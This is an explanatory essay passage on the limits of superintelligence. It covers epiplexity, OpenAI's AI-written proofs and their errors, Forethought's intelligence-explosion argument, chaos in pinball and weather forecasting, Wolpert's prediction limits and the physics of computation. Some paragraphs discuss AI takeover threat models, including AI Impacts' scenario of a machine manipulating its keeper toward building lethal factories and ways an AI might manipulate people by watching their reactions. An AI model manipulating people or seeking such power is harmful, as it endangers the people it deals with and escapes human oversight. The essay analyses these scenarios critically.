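In a companion experiment, his program saw only 16 digits of each sequence, but its predictions of the next 64 improved as he let it consider longer rules. With the longest rules allowed, averaging over all the rules that fitted was right 75% of the time, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same digits. But the program was choosing from a list of 11,250 rules that included the right one. Picking one rule from that list takes only about 13.5 bits of information, so whoever wrote the list had already narrowed the possibilities a great deal.

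AlphaZero, which reached superhuman chess from the rules alone in 2017, is a much more impressive demonstration. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win. A search then explored what could follow from those moves, and usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. AlphaZero played both sides this way until the game ended. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the final result, which improved later searches.

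So the inequality rules out omniscience for any mind whose data don't settle every fact, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. It applies to people too, and a machine could far surpass them by inferring more from the same data.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training method are both short, but the trained network is large and plays at a superhuman level. Yet by standard theories of information, AlphaZero gained almost no information from training, because these theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once.

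Their alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Suppose you want to send someone a large file in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program that predicts the file, then whatever extra bits the receiver needs to reconstruct it exactly. A longer program is worth sending if it predicts well enough to save more bits than it adds. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and pick the one that makes this total smallest:

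total = length of the program + average length of the extra bits

The length of that program is the epiplexity. The average length of the extra bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to a learner with that much computing power.

A file that repeats 01 has low entropy and low epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Random noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can do better than guess. A large collection of animal photographs has a lot of epiplexity, because a program can save many bits by learning about fur, eyes and legs. Shuffling the pixels destroys most of that structure.

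Computation can create structure that a learner with limited computing power can use. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells on a grid live and die, and patterns emerge that travel across the grid and interact. An observer with unlimited computing power could just apply the rules. One with less would do better to learn how the travelling patterns behave, although these patterns aren't part of the rules. Chess strategy is similar, since the rules of chess don't specify which positions are strong.

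But computation can also produce something that only looks like new information. A random number generator might stretch a secret 128-bit starting number into a million binary digits. By Shannon's measure, the result contains at most 128 bits of information. If the generator is secure, a learner with realistic computing power but without the starting number sees about a million bits of apparent noise and can learn almost nothing from them.

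Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues have proved only a modest result about how large it can get. If secure codes exist, the epiplexity of some kinds of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, so doubling the data might add only a fixed number of bits. They estimate epiplexity for real data by training neural networks and adding up how much worse the networks' predictions were during training than at the end.

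*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn about crises from a simulator even though the simulator follows fixed rules, because the model is given only the results and has to find the patterns in them. If it also had the simulator's code, there might be little left to learn. Either way, the simulation contains only the consequences of its designers' assumptions. If they assumed that house prices never fall across a whole country at once, even a billion simulated crises would not include such a fall.

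### Machine-made mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to test how much thought can achieve without measurement, because a proof depends only on axioms and logic. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either proof at the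 time of publication.

About 42% of the main results in this work have a version that a computer has checked in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two depended on it, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains. OpenAI also revised 14 others and has warned that the results without a Lean version may contain errors.

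Outside experts' assessments are similar. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts related to his field and found one that Lean had checked. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). By contrast, Quartz (2026) reported in August that Lean had checked every step of ten earlier proofs OpenAI released together.

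Even a successful check covers only the Lean code. OpenAI published a Lean version of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

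Like the people in Yudkowsky's story, the model had existing mathematics to build on, not just axioms. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Still, the checked proofs are strong evidence that a machine can get new and valuable results without new measurements, though they don't show that it can do so on demand. If each family of results answers one problem, the model produced something OpenAI chose to publish for about one problem in eleven. It may have needed more computing power or better ideas for the rest, but it didn't have to wait for any experiment.

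### Data shortages and an intelligence explosion

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine in how much it depends on new data. Researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, but they want systems that can do useful work outside them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow but not prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

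Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more of the kind of data it already has (quantity), better examples of skills already in its data (quality), or examples of skills missing from its data, such as operating a particular factory machine (coverage).

It admits that any of these could delay AI in matching human AI researchers. After that, it expects the amount of data to matter little, because better software lets a company reach the same ability with less data and computing power, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

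Quality is a bigger problem, because companies now get much of their best data from human experts. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or practising on tasks with checkable answers. Coverage is a problem too. Today's AI knows current methods from millions of human-written articles and programs, but when it invents a new method, it will have no such examples to learn from. Forethought calls the extra work needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

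It suggests that these problems would slow each step, but that each step would still be shorter than the last. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the delay grows with each step, so that they take 2, 4 and 8 times as long, each takes 24 months and progress no longer accelerates.

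So the argument depends on the delay staying roughly constant. Forethought thinks it will, because every step beyond human level lacks human examples to copy. That is reasonable for producing examples, but the machine also has to judge them. In mathematics, judging can stay fairly quick. OpenAI says, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, that its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution. No such checker exists for deciding which research programme will produce results in two years. Zenil thinks judging is the hard part of open-ended self-improvement, because a system that keeps getting better may also need better ways of judging itself.

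Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It accepts that a shortage of computing power could stop the explosion altogether, because some improvements work well only in larger training runs.

### A learner that needs far less data

The explosion would mainly produce AI that is very good at AI research. To do most other jobs, AI would need data about them, and Forethought's optimism depends on AI inventing a learner that needs no more examples than a person does. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in each job could give such a learner about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. Otherwise, a company might have to spend years or decades collecting millions of examples of every job.

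It suggests several ways to build such a learner, including better training methods, learning during use, practice on artificial data and entirely new designs. Human-level efficiency is possible, since people have it, but language models are still far from it. Forethought says it is unclear how much the efficiency of their training has improved.

It also has to explain why a learner developed inside a data centre would work outside one. It argues that trained networks transfer badly to new tasks but learning methods transfer well. AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go with the same learning method, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, a network design developed for language, also works for images and sound. The way people learn evolved for life on the savannah, but it also allows them to do string theory.

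These examples support the claim less strongly than Forethought suggests. Chess and Go both have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so moving between them is weak evidence about jobs that have neither. Human learning evolved in the physical world and later proved useful for abstract subjects, while Forethought's claim depends on transfer in the opposite direction. Forethought responds more convincingly to Reed's worry that an isolated AI couldn't tell which way of learning was best. An AI company could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it transferred well.

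Even a perfect learner would not learn everything from those 300 years of recordings, because they would contain a great many short tasks but none longer than four months. An AI could learn how foresters plant trees, but not which of this year's seedlings will be healthy in 20 years. Old records would help with familiar species and methods but not with new ones. The learner would have to wait for the result, like the perfect chooser in Luuk's model.

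Firms would also have to hand over their data, which many now refuse to do. Forethought expects AI companies to pay very high prices, or to train an AI that works only for the firm that supplied the data. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. The guess holds only if the explosion happens, the new learner works on real jobs, and firms cooperate quickly.

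### What thought can settle and what somebody has to measure

A question needs new data if its answer differs between possible worlds that all fit everything you know. You can estimate the odds of each answer, but you can't work out which one is correct by thinking alone. If the answer is the same in all of those worlds, what you know already implies it, and you only have to work it out.

| Thought can settle it | Somebody has to measure |
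|---|---|
| The best move in a chess position | The cards in a poker opponent's hand |
| Whether a theorem follows from the axioms of flat geometry | Whether space near the sun is flat |
| When a comet will return, given old sightings and the law of gravitation | Where to find a comet that nobody has seen |
| Whether a blood marker predicted death in people whose records are complete | Whether a new drug that improves the marker makes people live longer |

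Problems in the first column can still be far too hard for any real mind, so people sometimes measure instead. The strength of a new alloy follows in principle from the laws of quantum mechanics and the arrangement of its atoms, but engineers often stretch a sample until it breaks because that is much quicker than the calculation. Edison's search for a filament was similar.

Computation can also reduce the number of measurements that problems in the second column need. In Zenil's experiment, a program that was given true digits at random positions took 7.25 rounds on average to find the hidden rule. A program that requested the digit its predictions were least certain about took 5.04 rounds on average, but it still needed digits from the true sequence.

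On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of the 1,147-page proof before releasing it. If the proof is right, reasoning alone will have answered a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. But physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match their measurements, and the proof wouldn't give them the mass of the electron. They had to measure that because no known law implies it.

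## How far ahead the world can be predicted

Even a forecaster who knew every law governing the atmosphere would have to keep measuring its present state, because that state, unlike the mass of an electron, changes all the time. Those measurements always contain small errors, which grow over time. Physicists call a system chaotic if small errors in its starting state grow exponentially, meaning that they multiply by the same factor in each equal period of time.

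### What better measurements buy

The prediction horizon is how far ahead you can predict a system before the error is as large as the thing you are predicting. If errors grow at a rate g, it is:

prediction horizon = (1/g) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every day and today's instruments are good enough for a ten-day forecast. Instruments ten times as precise would add only 3.3 days. A twenty-day forecast would need instruments about a thousand times as precise, and a thirty-day forecast about a million times. A more intelligent forecaster might find better equations, or work out the present state more accurately from the same readings, but it wouldn't change the rate at which errors grow, because that is a property of the system.

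In an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger applies this to a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm wide. The player launches the ball and hopes it will bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls launched on paths a tiny distance d apart hit the curved disk at points where its surface faces slightly different ways. The surface angles differ by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius, and the bounce doubles the difference to 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart, which is 5d for these disks. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, so a ball that should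 hit the centre of a disk could miss it.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 21.9 |

Each row follows from the formula, and ten times better measurement always buys about 1.4 more bounces.

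Quantum mechanics would stop anyone, however intelligent, from predicting the game for more than about 22 bounces. Heninger puts the limit at 12, because he takes quantum mechanics to prevent anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more precisely you fix an object's position, the less precisely you can fix its velocity, but this trade-off is much weaker for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise is an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. That extra precision adds only ten bounces, so the corrected figure still supports Heninger's argument that the game can't be predicted far ahead.

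*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that even a superintelligence couldn't forecast a chaotic system far ahead. It defines superintelligence as a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. This is a far higher standard than outperforming the best people, so the limit applies to any lesser mind too. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could often predict the system's statistics. Anyone can look up how often it rains in Paris in July, for example, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. In some chaotic systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

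"Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience" is right about the claim in its title. It also argues that some tasks have a "low ceiling", which leaves little room for a machine to do better than people, but pinball is a poor example of such a task. A player who can aim to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, while one with atomic precision can predict 12. A machine could therefore predict six times as far ahead as a person, though it would still be far from omniscient.

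### Doing well without a long forecast

Professional pinball players have a strategy that works consistently, as Heninger admits, although he also argues that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan one. They catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

Critics have pointed out that his argument would apply to people too, yet chaos hasn't stopped them from building cities or going to the moon. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better, you would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish how many useful regularities remain. AI Impacts doesn't claim that people have found them all. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), its list of such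 arguments, acknowledges that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

Critics also reply that a sensible planner avoids depending on what it can't predict. Someone who hires a hall for a wedding doesn't need to know whether it will rain. Chaos does rule out one kind of plan found in stories about dangerous AI. AI Impacts describes a machine whose remark to its keeper slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he sees, starting a long chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could foresee where such a chain would lead, but a machine that wanted a factory could pay someone to build it. This reply is limited because a safe plan may cost more, as hiring a hall does, or may not exist, and a farmer who can plant only two crops still gains from a forecast.

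You can also steer a system that you can't forecast. In Heninger's game, nobody may touch the ball after the launch. Suppose instead that a machine can measure the ball's path after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre and give the ball a small push. By the next disk the error has grown to half a millimetre, and the machine measures and corrects the path again. The machine can keep the ball between the disks for as long as it keeps working, although without the pushes the ball's path would be unpredictable after about three bounces. By Touchette and Lloyd's reasoning, the machine needs at least 2.3 new bits of information per bounce, because errors grow fivefold each time. Engineers do something similar when they use magnets to hold a turbulent plasma in place inside an experimental fusion reactor.

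Steering relies on fresh information and quick action instead of foresight. At a metre per second, the ball reaches the next disk in a twentieth of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, and by then the ball has bounced four times and the error is 625 times as large. This reply therefore supports the view that immediate access to information would make a decision-maker much more capable. Steering helps less with decisions that nobody can revise, such as where to build a dam, and it fails if the machine loses contact with whatever it is steering.

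The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because rules of thumb replace detailed prediction. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a human chief executive with AI advisers might compete successfully with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, since it takes skill to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. The Swedish data are also weak evidence, because voters and boards may choose leaders partly for their charm, and the data can't show how a mind far above the human range would perform in those jobs.

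### Better data and better models in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a good test of these arguments because researchers can change the starting data and the forecasting model separately. Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead.

According to the formula for the prediction horizon, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days, so with good enough instruments you could forecast as far ahead as you liked. But in the atmosphere, smaller errors seem to grow faster. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how this happens. A tiny error changes which clouds form and where, and within 6 to 12 hours the whole cloud pattern is different. The disturbance then spreads from the clouds and grows to the size of whole weather systems,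 until after about two weeks even the largest patterns are unpredictable.

To see why this sets a fixed limit, suppose each step to a larger scale takes twice as long as the one before, and the last takes eight days. The earlier steps take four days, two days, one day and so on, so the total never reaches 16 days, however small the first error is. Selz and Craig use the name "butterfly effect" only for this kind of error growth.

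Their earlier study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. They ran each model several times from starting states that differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, then again with differences a thousandth as large. The two models roughly agreed in the first case. In the second, ICON's forecasts spread apart very quickly in the first few hours, while Pangu's separated almost as slowly as before. After three days, the spread in Pangu's winds, measured as energy, was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON's. Anyone who relied on Pangu alone would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

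Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Errors grew quickly in some of them, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the model was run on a different kind of processor. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. These models also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

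Still, AI models now beat conventional ones on many measures of accuracy. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both this accuracy and the models' lack of a butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. A model trained on these data learns how storms affect the larger weather on average. It doesn't have to follow individual storms, so it avoids the errors that grow inside them.

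A test of this used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models that saw every variable at every time step reproduced the fast growth of errors, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than models that had seen only the slow variables at longer intervals. The weather model Pangu follows the same pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time shows something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days, though it also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal forecaster could have ignored the extra detail, so the problem lies in how these models learn from it.

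Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely matched today, whereas a neural network learns general patterns from all the records. Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, yet the existing data contained useful regularities that earlier methods had not found. This is good evidence against the idea that chaos leaves little for a better mind to discover.

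### How much a perfect starting point would help

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) left GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, unchanged and adjusted only its starting data. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared its forecast with the weather over the following 14 days, then repeatedly adjusted the starting state to make the forecast fit better. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of those times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, about twice the traditional limit. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim take this as proof that some starting states would allow much longer forecasts, though nobody knows how to find them before the weather happens.

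But they used the later weather to choose the starting states, and the 27.5 days of useful forecasts fall within the 32 days they had fitted. The adjustments could therefore be compensating for GraphCast's mistakes as well as correcting the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. When they gave the 732 adjusted states to Pangu, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

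A follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens this doubt. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state and 80% when they adjusted both. A good fit therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting data or the model.

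Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu. The new starting states, used alone, cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu's by 21% instead of 14%. Changes that help two different models are more likely to be real corrections, though the models may share some mistakes. Vonich and Hakim say they are now less certain that their 30-day forecasts show a longer limit to predictability, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

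Better knowledge of the present would still help, but probably by much less than 86%. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate from conventional models that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics and polar regions to about 15 days.

### Why people's lives are hard to predict

Human behaviour may be chaotic too. AI Impacts points out that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and that errors in predicting them typically become large in less than a second. If the same is true of the whole brain, even a perfect copy of your brain would soon behave differently from you. AI Impacts suggests that this would make people harder to manipulate, because a machine couldn't test thousands of arguments on a simulation of you and pick the one that worked. But nobody knows how much the chaos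 in neurons affects what people decide, and a good deal of behaviour is predictable. A manipulator also doesn't need an exact forecast, because it can watch how you react and try something else, as the machine on the pinball board corrects the ball after each bounce.

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, to measure how well anyone could predict people's lives over several years. They used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth around 2000 and had recorded nearly 13,000 facts about each family by the time the child was nine. They gave 160 teams these data, along with what had happened to half the families by the time the child was 15. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the other families, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether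 the main carer had lost a job.

The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where guessing the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. A simple formula that used four facts about each family did almost as well as the best teams.

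The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They had probably found most of what current methods could get from those data. The outcomes may still have been predictable, because 4,242 families is a small number from which to learn how 13,000 facts combine.

Ian Lundberg, Salganik and several colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed, and published their findings in 2024. They distinguish errors that no method could avoid with the same data from errors caused by having too few examples to learn from. The data couldn't include anything that happened after the child was nine, left out things nobody had thought to ask about, and contained only rough measures of others.

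A machine with access to much more of a family's life could fill in what the survey left out, and a better learner might need fewer families. But when the child was nine, neither could know about a chance friendship that would begin at 12. The error from such events is irreducible in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but 40 interviews can't show how large it is. A social worker, unlike the teams, can visit the family again when the child is 12.

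### Predictors inside the world they predict

Laplace's demon observes the universe without affecting it. A real predictor is part of the world, and its predictions can change what happens.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of its own forecast. Suppose 90% of drivers would use a bridge if a radio station forecast that nobody would, and each additional ten percentage points in the forecast put off another 6% of drivers. If the station forecasts 80%, only 42% will use the bridge. But if it forecasts 56%, about 56% will, so the forecast is right even though everyone has heard it. With a yes-or-no forecast, there may be no correct answer to announce. If all the drivers stay away when the station predicts a traffic jam and all set out when it doesn't, the forecast is wrong either way. The station could still predict correctly if it kept the prediction secret.

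In 2008, the physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit that doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws of physics. He counts anything as a predictor, or "inference device", if someone can set it up with a question and it ends up showing yes or no. It can predict a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer.

Suppose someone asks the device, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it shows yes, it is wrong, because its answer was not no. If it shows no, it is also wrong, because its answer was no. So no device can reliably predict everything, because it can't reliably predict its own answer to this question.

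A similar argument applies to two devices, A and B, when A has to answer "Will B answer yes?" and B has to answer "Will A answer no?" If A is always right, it answers yes exactly when B does. If B is always right, it answers yes exactly when A answers no. If both are always right, A answers yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible. As long as people can set up each device independently of the other, the two can't both reliably predict each other.

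Wolpert's theorem rules out an omniscient predictor inside the universe, even one with perfect data and unlimited computing power. Superintelligence doesn't require omniscience, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem also allows one device to predict another, as long as the second can't reliably predict the first, so a machine might predict people very well while they can't reliably predict it.

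Rivals of equal ability are a bigger practical problem, because neither can fully simulate the other. A planner would struggle to simulate an economy full of other AIs for the same reason. A weaker rival can also protect itself by acting at random. For example, suppose you and a superintelligence each secretly choose heads or tails, and it wins if the choices match. If you choose by tossing a fair coin, it will win half the time, however intelligent it is.

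Choosing at random protects a player only while the choice stays secret. A robot hand at the University of Tokyo beats people at rock-paper-scissors every time, and it would beat even someone who chose by rolling a die. It uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the person's hand is starting to make, then forms the winning shape before the person has finished.

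## What physics allows a thinking machine

Nothing carries information faster than light, so nobody can have literally instantaneous access to distant facts. If a robot hand's camera had to send pictures to a computer on the far side of the Earth, the reply would take at least 0.13 seconds, because light needs that long to travel 20,000 kilometres there and 20,000 back. Through real cables the round trip would take about 0.2 seconds, because light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space. Either delay would make the hand visibly late, so it needs its computer nearby.

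### How far a fast mind can reach

A delay of a fifth of a second doesn't matter for most decisions, but it is a much bigger problem for a mind that thinks very fast. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall "over the course of several hours". That is an overestimate, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes. A message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take 22 minutes.

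According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks such a mind might cope with a slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual one. Sandberg (1999) estimates how small in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. A human-like mind running at normal speed could therefore be up to 30,000 kilometres wide before it had to slow down to keep its parts synchronized. A faster mind has to be proportionally smaller.

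| Speed compared with a person | Greatest width | How long a message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 100 | 300 km | 13 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3 km | 22 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 30 m | 37 hours |

At these widths, a signal can cross the mind only once in each tenth of a second of the mind's own time. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses a brain in about a millisecond, so it could cross a hundred times in a tenth of a second. A machine that needed as many crossings would have to be a hundred times narrower than the table shows, or 30 metres wide at 10,000 times human speed.

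The alternative is to divide the mind into parts. Sandberg points out that the brain already does this, with quick, low-level systems handling most of perception and movement and slower ones intervening when needed. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, describes a hierarchy in which each part keeps its own components synchronized but communicates with other parts more slowly. The universe might seem frozen to the individual members but appear to move at a convenient speed to the whole.

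*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* argues that a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. By that standard people aren't of one mind either, because we become conscious of some of our own actions several hundred milliseconds after lower-level systems have carried them out. Still, if one part of a mind has to wait 22 minutes for a reply from another, both may have reached their own conclusions by then. They would have to reconcile these, much as the copies in Patel's automated firm have to merge what they have learned.

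### Deciding on the spot

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who mostly expect AI to centralise decisions, accept that these delays will keep some of them local. Trading firms, for example, put their computers close to the exchange's. A commenter on the forum post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* says that trading machines can't usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because the market changes before the message arrives. Light travels 3 kilometres in ten microseconds.

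Mars is a more extreme case. Light takes about 4.3 to 21 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give that range as the round-trip delay. A rover could wait 40 minutes for a braking command from Earth, so its onboard computer has to make that decision.

A rover that decides locally can still make the same decisions as a machine on Earth. The machine on Earth could send its instructions in advance, or put a copy of itself in the rover. The copy would have the same skills and goals, but neither machine would know what the other had learned in the past few minutes.

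### What it costs to send and erase a bit

Shannon also found the greatest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably:

capacity = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

W is the channel's frequency range in hertz, S is the signal power, and N is the noise power. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Doubling the signal power increases that rate by about a tenth, while doubling the frequency range increases it by about four fifths, even though this also doubles the noise.

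Erasing information has a minimum cost in energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out:

energy to erase one bit ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics don't allow two different pasts to become exactly the same present, so the difference has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. The minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a hundredth of that near the temperature of deep space. Sending a bit through a channel with thermal noise requires the same minimum energy.

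If eight billion people each take in a billion bits per second through their senses, Landauer's limit would in principle allow a machine to erase all of that data as fast as it arrived using about 0.02 watts. The limit is therefore no obstacle to taking in everything that everyone on Earth sees and hears.

In principle, thinking need not use any energy. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) describes how Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. But a real computer makes mistakes, and correcting a mistake erases the record of it, which uses energy. Sandberg adds that observing the world causes a similar problem, because a machine can clear its memory by running its own calculations backwards but can't do the same with the outside world. A mind that keeps observing will eventually have to erase some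 of its memory, and erasing each bit uses energy.

Today's machines use far more energy than the minimum. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, which would mean 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules each, about 7 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second on up to 700 watts, so each takes over 100 million times the minimum. One arithmetic operation involves many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but it still leaves much room for improvement.

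### The fastest possible computer

In the 1960s, the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast any piece of matter can process information. Its energy is mc², and he divided this by Planck's constant, h, which links energy to frequency in quantum mechanics:

Bremermann's limit = mc²/h

For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later found a sounder limit. They proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time of h/4E to change into a clearly different state, so:

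operations per second ≤ 4E/h

A kilogram of matter could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its energy went into computing, which is exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage:

bits ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

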